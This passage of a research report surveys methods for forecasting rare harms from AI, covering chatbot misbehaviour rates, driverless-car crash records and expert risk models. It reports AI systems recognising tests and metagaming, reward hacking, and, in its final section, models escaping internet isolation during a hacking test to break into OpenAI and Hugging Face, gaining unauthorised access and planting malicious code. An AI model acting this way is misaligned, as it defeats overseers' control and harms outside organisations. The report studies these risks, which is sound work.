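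| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Model states that it is being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| Tests of ability | 99–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

The copy mostly recognised tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The simulation avoids most of these clues because real people wrote the messages.

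These figures show that the simulation resembled real use, but they don't show how much test awareness changes a failure rate. They also cover only one model. On the September 2026 coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of test awareness in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's simulated sessions and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed these signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

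That check can't detect awareness that a model does not put into words. The problem may also be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. If a newer model recognises simulations more often than the old one, even a comparison between two simulations will be biased in the newer model's favour.

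### Forecasts from public conversations

Only developers can see their users' recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply.

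Forecasts based on WildChat conversations had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

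Some errors are much larger than the average. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, with 95% of forecasts within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Errors in the six categories most closely linked to using tools and carrying out long tasks were about 37 times as large as in the rest. WildChat contains few such tasks, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user.

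Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the real one, although people wrote those messages before the behaviour existed. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new behaviour if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Their ranking was almost the same as one from Petri, an automated testing tool made by Anthropic, for the 11 models that appeared in both. They had no data on real use from the other developers, so this comparison did not test any forecast of failure rates. They note that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

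### What the comparison with real use leaves out

All these forecasts and checks come from OpenAI. The main study left out business customers, software that connects to the models directly, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Failure rates in those settings could be quite different.

Forecasts and outcomes also agree partly because the same grader measures both. If the grader misses half of all harmful replies before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though both are half the true rate. OpenAI found a grader error when GPT-5.5 scored badly on chosen prompts about hate. The grader had marked translations of hateful text as harmful, although OpenAI's rules allow them.

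Graders also work best on the kinds of misbehaviour that their instructions cover. OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents by removing or nearly removing one category at a time from the instructions. The monitor still detected 95% of the serious cases in that category, but it rated fewer than half of them as serious. OpenAI's staff mainly review cases rated as serious.

For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, as Williams and colleagues had predicted. The only new kind they know of in the whole period was calculator hacking. They found that their audit would have caught it before GPT-5.1's release, but they ran that test after the release, and the behaviour was fairly common. The result is therefore only weak evidence of how well the audit would find rare misbehaviour.

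Some failures show up only in how people respond. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used language models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and judge whether ChatGPT was to blame. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in such conversations. In one, it wrote code that deleted a user's data, and the mistake became clear only from the user's complaint, which a simulation that stops after one reply would not include.

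OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Forecasting rarer events would require either importance sampling or Jones and colleagues' method of extrapolating from the riskiest conversations.

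## Crash forecasts for driverless cars

Driverless cars have one of the longest public records of rare physical harm from AI systems. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report the cars' crashes, so outsiders can compare some forecasts with what happened on the road. The best data come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities and, unlike most of its competitors, publishes how many miles they drive.

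### How many miles a road test needs

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. US road crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. With F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, the calculation behind the rule of three gives the number of miles needed for 95% confidence:

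n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20%, testers would need to see about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

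Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock's benchmark requires, but there were deaths along the way. *Data* (2026), a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. This death counts under the benchmark, which includes all deaths, whoever is at fault. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

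The calculation also ignores anything the developer knew before the road test. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that nobody would build a driverless car without precautions that justify some confidence in advance, and that the useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. For example, a regulator might be 90% sure that a car's death rate is a fifth of the human rate, and otherwise think the two are equal. About 86 million miles without a death would raise that confidence to 95%. The regulator needs fewer miles, but has to justify the initial 90% by other means.

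### Counting less serious crashes

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without an injury would show that a car's injury rate is no worse than the human one. A forecaster can therefore count the less serious crashes and assume a ratio:

serious crashes = injury crashes × (human serious crashes / human injury crashes).

A simple model with no fitted parameters assumes that a driverless car's crashes have the same mix of severities as human drivers' crashes. Its forecast of severe crashes will be too high if the car's collisions are mostly gentle, and too low if the car avoids small scrapes but sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian.

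### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are more common than crashes of any kind. A standard measure of a near miss is time to collision, the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. It reaches zero when they collide. If a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is two seconds.

Forecasters record the shortest time to collision in each hour of driving, put a minus sign in front of it so that the most dangerous values are the highest, and fit a curve from extreme value theory. The chance of a crash in an hour is then

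1 − exp(−[1 + ξ(0 − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)),

where μ is the location of the curve, σ its spread and ξ the shape of its tail. Suppose that μ is −3 seconds and σ is 0.3 seconds. If ξ is zero, which is the Gumbel shape used earlier for chatbots, the formula approaches one crash in about 22,000 hours. If ξ is 0.1, it gives one in about 1,000 hours. If ξ is −0.1, the tail ends exactly at zero and a crash is practically impossible. Forecasters can rarely measure ξ precisely enough in a modest sample to tell these cases apart.

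The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a model by Anis and colleagues that used measurements from driverless cars' sensors to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. A later version added near misses with roadside infrastructure.

Forecasting serious harm from near misses depends on two assumptions. The first is that crashes are more extreme near misses with the same causes. This fails if a car brakes well for every hazard it detects but occasionally doesn't detect one, because few near misses may precede such a crash. The second is a ratio between crashes and serious injuries, which is needed because the curve forecasts only contact.

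### Simulating crashes

Simulation is the most mechanistic of these approaches because the car's driving software can respond to each situation. Waymo first used it to find out what would have happened if its human safety drivers had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists 18 actual and 29 simulated collisions and minor contacts, so simulation more than doubled the number of events available for study.

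In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo collected records of fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where the company operated. They reconstructed the vehicles' movements in 72 of these crashes, then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software, producing 91 simulations.

In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash, and it avoided a collision every time. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 82% of those collisions and reduced the severity of another 10%. The remaining 8% were about as severe as before, and in all of them another vehicle hit the car it was driving from behind.

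To turn such results into a crash rate, a forecaster would use

new rate = Σ hᵢrᵢ + u,

where hᵢ is the human rate for crashes of type i, rᵢ is the share that would still happen with the software driving, and u is the rate of crashes that human drivers don't have. Reconstructions can estimate rᵢ but provide no information about u. Scanlon and colleagues accordingly warn that the crashes may not represent those a driverless fleet would have, and that their results are not a comprehensive estimate of its safety. They also ran only one version of each crash, without varying the uncertain details.

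Waymo uses its larger set of simulated tests to help decide whether a software version is ready for release, not to forecast crashes per mile. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares the software with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the road, counting all collisions and, separately, those likely to cause serious injury.

A simulator can estimate a crash rate if it generates ordinary traffic in realistic proportions, but most of the simulated miles will be uneventful. Accelerated testing, which Shuo Feng and colleagues developed in a 2023 paper in *Nature*, addresses this with importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulation and gives the resulting crashes less weight. If real drivers cut in dangerously once in 100,000 miles and simulated drivers do so once in 10 miles, each resulting crash gets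 a weight of 1/10,000.

The weights are accurate only if the model of ordinary traffic is accurate. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the forecast for those crashes will be half the true rate, however many miles the simulator runs. The simulated car also has to make the same mistakes as the real one. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated that Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, would crash about once every 240 miles, over 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. But the test gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by failing to see something.

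### Waymo's crash record

The table shows Waymo's published crash rates for its first 271.3 million driverless miles. The crash counts were calculated from the published reductions. The intervals come from the exact Poisson method, with the human rate treated as known.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
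|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The count of three serious crashes may be too low, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only after a police report confirms the severity. It marks cases as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

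The figures cover surface streets but not freeways. Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), used the first 56.7 million miles. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a later analysis by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covered 127 million miles and adjusted the human benchmark for when and where the taxis drive. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark (95% interval 77–88%), 86% fewer airbag crashes (80–93%) and 90% fewer serious crashes (78–100%).

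### Disputes over the human benchmark

Drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate it uses for human drivers to compensate. Without this adjustment, its estimated reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) points out that such adjustments assume that the crashes people don't report resemble the minor ones that driverless car companies have to report.

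Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes or maybe for only 22% of the crashes, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles. The judgments are subjective, but two of the three researchers had to agree on each one or settle it by discussion.

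By this method, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the results by city: 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis, although both analyses rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

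Crashes are more common in the dense areas where Waymo's taxis do much of their driving, so Waymo gives those areas more weight in its benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas instead, which probably makes their comparison less favourable to Waymo.

Another objection is that the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes a stricter standard from Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University: a careful and competent driver who adapts to the situation. Under that standard, the Waymo that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica would be judged by whether it had been driving cautiously enough for a chaotic drop-off, not by how quickly it reacted. Nobody knows how many miles such careful drivers cover, so researchers can't easily calculate a crash rate for them.

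### How the forecasts compare with the record

Waymo's website compares its taxis' crash rate with that of human drivers, but not with a rate the company forecast. Some rough checks are still possible, although they use calculations made after the outcomes were known.

For common injuries, the early rate was a fairly good guide to the later one. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million miles, compared with 0.67 in the latest data. The early rate was therefore too low by a factor of 1.6, which is a small error for a rate based on about three crashes. As a share of the human benchmark, the rate changed even less, from 15% to 18%, but the benchmark also changed as Waymo entered new cities and revised its methods. The first version of the early study reported an 85% reduction from the benchmark, and the journal version reported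 80%, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

The severity ratio was less accurate. Human drivers have about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. Applied to Waymo's 183 injury crashes, this ratio gives about ten serious ones, and the same calculation from airbag crashes gives about 11. Waymo recorded three. If the expected number were ten, the chance of three or fewer would be about 1%. The ratio probably overpredicted because the mix of crashes changed. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96% and single-vehicle injury crashes by 97%, but front-to-rear collisions, which are usually milder, fell by only 48%.

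The reconstructed crashes give a lower forecast. The software still had a collision in seven of the 91 simulations, or 8%. If the same share of human drivers' serious crashes remained, Waymo would have had between four and five serious crashes. Three are about 28 times as likely under this forecast as under the severity ratio. However, if three more crashes turned out to be serious, the total of six would be only about twice as likely. The comparison also applies the results of Scanlon and colleagues beyond what they studied, which was fatal crashes in one city.

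Their study was more clearly right about which crashes would remain. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier data. Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos only 40% less often. An analyst might have guessed this without a simulation, since a driverless car can do little to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind.

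Researchers can't test near-miss models with Waymo's public data alone, because the company publishes its crashes and miles driven but not its near misses. *TeraSim* compares its simulated crash rate with that of human drivers, but this comparison doesn't show whether the same software would crash as often on real roads.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

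Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from two reports commissioned by Cruise. The investigators found no hardware or software fault, so the car had behaved as its design allowed. Its software had predicted paths for the other car and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but did not consider that two other road users might hit each other. The taxi then lost track of the pedestrian and ran her over. It classified the impact as a side collision and began pulling over, which was supposed to make the situation safer. It could have dragged her for up to 100 feet, but it stopped early because it detected a problem with its own movement.

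An analyst could write the probability of this harm as a chain:

P(someone lands in the taxi's path) × P(the taxi runs over them) × P(it drives on with them underneath).

One of the reports acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. An analyst who used human crashes to estimate the last probability would therefore have set it very low. If human drivers drove on without investigating in 1% of such cases and the taxi did so in half, the forecast would be 50 times too low. Most of this harm is counted under u in the earlier formula for simulated crashes.

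Each of the easier forecasting methods could miss the taxi dragging the pedestrian after the impact. A severity ratio taken from human crashes applies only if the driverless car behaves like a human driver after an impact. Time to collision reaches zero when the taxi first touches the pedestrian, so it can't measure what happens afterwards. A simulation that stops at the impact leaves out the dragging, and one that continues will include it only if the simulated sensors lose track of a person under the car. Cruise staff called the demand that the car keep track of a pedestrian in this situation an "insane hypothetical", which suggests that they would not have tested for it.

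A count of road injuries would have included the dragging only after it happened. Once investigators knew the mechanism, they could identify a remedy without waiting for more cases. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed a remote operator's permission before moving again. Operators connected to it within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving. Cruise suspended its public service after the crash, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

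A crash count can also omit a pathway to harm if it defines crashes too narrowly. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway that it was not equipped to use, where it stopped in a traffic lane. Understanding AI reports that an SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo reported the crash to regulators, but its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways and crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo.

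## Risk models built from expert judgment

For harms with no record to check forecasts against, such as a pandemic started with a chatbot's help or AI systems taking power from people, analysts describe a series of steps that would lead to the harm and ask experts how likely each step is. Driverless cars, by contrast, have crashed often enough for researchers to check some forecasts against the record.

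Cyberattacks are an intermediate case. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can base their estimates on decades of breach reports, while biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened.

### SaferAI's model of a ransomware gang

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published one of the most detailed models of this kind. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each type,

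yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

They first estimated these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. In their worked example, a gang of about ten people breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steals their data, encrypts their systems and demands a ransom. The attack steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics.

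| Step | Most likely chance of success | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find the valuable systems | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
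| Encrypt the systems | 80% | 60–90% |

The product of the nine most likely values is 6.4%. Murray and colleagues also estimated that there are about 10 such gangs, that each makes 200 attempts a year, and that a successful attack costs the victim about $815,000, mostly for recovery. Together, these figures give 128 successful attacks and about $104 million of damage a year.

Some of the inputs are themselves products of several estimates. To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues started with 700 affiliates, the groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by larger criminal organisations. They multiplied this number by the shares of affiliates that are the right size, attack companies of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and break in by this route. Published figures on how often ransomware attacks involve data theft ranged from 30% to 96%, and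 they used 40% for the share that both steal and encrypt data.

The estimated number of attempts a year depends on whether the data describe one person or a whole gang. LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, had about three victims a year per affiliate. Murray and colleagues assumed that one person succeeds three or four times a year, multiplied by ten for the gang, and divided by a success rate of about 10%, which gave 350 attempts. But they define an affiliate in this model as the whole gang, in which case the LockBit figure implies only about 30 attempts. Other data they used did describe individuals. They settled on 200, mainly because they thought a gang of this size could manage about 150.

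If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the published ranges imply that the total is typically off by a factor of nearly 5. About half of this uncertainty comes from the number of gangs, which ranges from 1 to 40. Dividing the attack into finer steps would therefore do little to improve the forecast.

### From benchmark scores to attack probabilities

To estimate how AI changes these numbers, Murray and colleagues used two tests of hacking ability, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). They ranked each test's tasks by difficulty and asked experts to suppose that an AI system could solve every task up to a certain level. The experts then estimated each factor for an attacker with full access to that system.

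Nine cybersecurity experts did this for the ransomware scenario. They considered ten factors at five levels of ability, so each expert made 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them.

Murray and colleagues connected the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to those that depend on it. The benchmark score B comes first, so a more capable AI system can raise the probabilities of many steps together. A successful attacker has to pass every step, so experts only had to judge each one given success at the step before:

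P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B).

A computer then picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculated the damage. Repeating this many times gave a distribution of yearly damage.

For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the roles of five invented experts. In the ransomware scenario, which the human experts also assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the model's.

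The AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. They reduced it in the other two, partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. For quantities, Murray and colleagues used a distribution with a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest value, b the highest and m the most likely. If the most likely value stays at 10 gangs but the range narrows from 1–60 to 5–20, the mean falls from 16.8 to 10.8, which would reduce expected damage by more than a third.

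AI systems have probably matched superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) on a general forecasting test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That is some reason to take the simulated experts seriously. But Murray and colleagues had no data linking benchmark scores to real attacks, so they could not check either group's estimates of the effect of AI. They describe their results as illustrative and say readers should not treat them as forecasts.

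The models do not include improvements in defence, and experts' ranges may not capture rare attacks with enormous costs. Modelling entirely new kinds of attack would need a different method.

### Carlsmith's chain and the dispute over multi-step estimates

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied similar reasoning to a catastrophe with no precedent. He divided the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

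| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand their situation and outperform people at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still seem worth using | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
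| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Much of the disagreement with other forecasters concerns the two premises he put at 40%. Someone who put both at 80% and accepted his other probabilities would get 21%.

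Critics also object to the method of multiplying probabilities across stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls it the multiple-stage fallacy because a forecaster can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. His example is a 2015 estimate by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and given him a 50% chance at each.

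One cause of such errors is that forecasters don't raise the later probabilities enough. Suppose a forecaster considers two views equally likely. In one, each of six steps has a 90% chance, and in the other each has a 30% chance. The chance of all six steps happening is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, or about 27%. If the forecaster instead uses the average of 60% for every step, the result is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Success at the first step is evidence for the 90% view, so the forecaster should raise the second step to 75%, and the later ones further still. SaferAI's simulation partly avoids this error by taking all its values from one expert at a time.

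Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, argues that catastrophe could happen in many ways and that avoiding it requires many things to go right. If so, a model of a single chain of events would omit most of the risk. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar problem on a small scale when AI agents reached the right answer by routes that the milestones did not include.

Chains can also give answers that are too high. If experts are reluctant to put any step below 10%, a three-step chain can never give less than 1 in 1,000, even if the true figure is 1 in a million. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen, so the main alternative, judging the whole story at once, is also biased upward. Whether a chain's estimate is too high or too low therefore depends on the chain. Nobody can use outcomes to check which way Carlsmith's estimate errs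 before 2070 unless the catastrophe happens.

### Incident counts as base rates

The simplest alternative to a chain is to count past incidents. Public collections include the AI Incident Database, the MIT AI Incident Tracker and the OECD AI Incidents Monitor, all of which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites. They rely heavily on news coverage, so their counts combine several quantities:

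reported incidents = uses × incident rate × share noticed × share reported.

If use doubles and the share of incidents that people notice rises from 10% to 20%, reports quadruple even though the incident rate stays the same. Forecasters seldom know the amount of use, the incident rate, or the share of incidents that people notice.

Cybercrime has much better records, but Murray and colleagues found similar problems there. Attackers mostly publicise their successes, while victims may hide attacks to protect their reputations and can't report the ones they never detect. Definitions vary even more. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Murray and colleagues calculated that this would mean about 160,000 a year for each person involved, compared with their own estimate of 20 per person for the gang. The larger count probably includes every phishing email or scan for weaknesses.

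Past incidents can still help analysts think of risks. The tool *RiskLens* (2026) recommends past incidents relevant to a new product. Its developers evaluated the recommendations and ran a study with 21 users, but they did not set out to test whether past incidents forecast later ones. For a harm that has never happened, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the rate, such as 0.6 cases a year after five years without one.

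### The record on AI capabilities

Forecasters have a much longer record of predicting what AI systems can do than of predicting the harm those systems cause. The largest set of forecasts about catastrophic risks comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose outcomes are now known. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of more recent forecasts, including Todd's own.

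| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Yes |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% a year early |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

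The largest forecasting error in Todd's review was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026.

Errors in forecasting benchmark scores carry over into risk models that depend on those scores. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecast for Cybench in 2025 was 20 percentage points too low, although forecasts for several other benchmarks were close. Anyone using SaferAI's model to forecast damage in a given year would first have to forecast the Cybench score.

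In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It may have beaten the no-change method, but it did not beat the trend method. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the simple methods did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. A no-change forecast will usually score well on such questions until one of those events occurs.

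The tournament also gave no good reason to prefer one side's estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about risk by 2100 were all close to zero.

### The record on harm

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have often been more accurate, or have erred in the other direction. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in one tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, including economic ones to a lesser extent.

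The clearest evidence about harm comes from biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

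Observing outcomes will barely test these estimates, because a year without an epidemic would change the odds between 0.3% and 1.5% by only about 1%. But researchers can test some of the intermediate steps. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models, some of which had their biological safeguards removed.

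Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to forecast the results. The table shows the median forecasts.

| Share of novices completing all three tasks | With internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

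The overall forecast for the group with language models was too high by a factor of 5. Chance cannot explain an error this large, even though the actual rates represent only about five people in one group and four in the other. Virologists, who know the most about this work, made the least accurate forecast. However, the groups of forecasters were small, and this is only one trial.

The result also shows that forecasters can misjudge harm if they infer it from a model's capability. Language models outscored expert virologists on the troubleshooting test in 2025, but access to them did not measurably help these novices. Newer models may help more, and Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected success rates to rise in later trials.

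After forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of their first estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. When they imagined a later trial in which 25% of novices with language models and 5% of those without succeeded, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. If the risk came from a single chain of steps that all had to happen, making one step five times as likely would raise the total risk fivefold. The smaller increase would fit a model in which only about a third of the risk came from novices and the rest from skilled people or laboratory accidents.

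### Agents that attacked outside systems

The incidents of mid-2026 offer an out-of-sample test of whether forecasters had thought of the right pathway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that several of the company's models got around the controls isolating them from the internet during a July test of their hacking ability, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that the models were trying to get the answers to the test.

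Other cases soon came to light. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations after a testing company mistakenly gave the models internet access. In tests where the UK's AI Security Institute had allowed internet access, an agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project.

Yudkowsky and Soares described this kind of behaviour in advance. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that writes about AI risk, quotes their prediction that a model able to run its own code could "probably find some way to break out" of its container. They named the mechanism correctly, but the quoted prediction has no date or numerical probability, so it can't be scored.

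None of the quantitative forecasts described above included a probability for this pathway. All nine of SaferAI's scenarios begin with a human attacker, so they could not cover an attack that nobody ordered, whatever numbers were used. Carlsmith's chain includes AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes, but its fourth premise requires over $1 trillion of damage. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) simulates this pathway, but it appeared in September, after the event.

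80,000 Hours reports that in May 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, listed 44 cases of agents inside AI companies knowingly overstepping their instructions. One OpenAI model had tried to hack METR's own systems. The list gave forecasters reason to expect more cases, even without a theory of why they happened.

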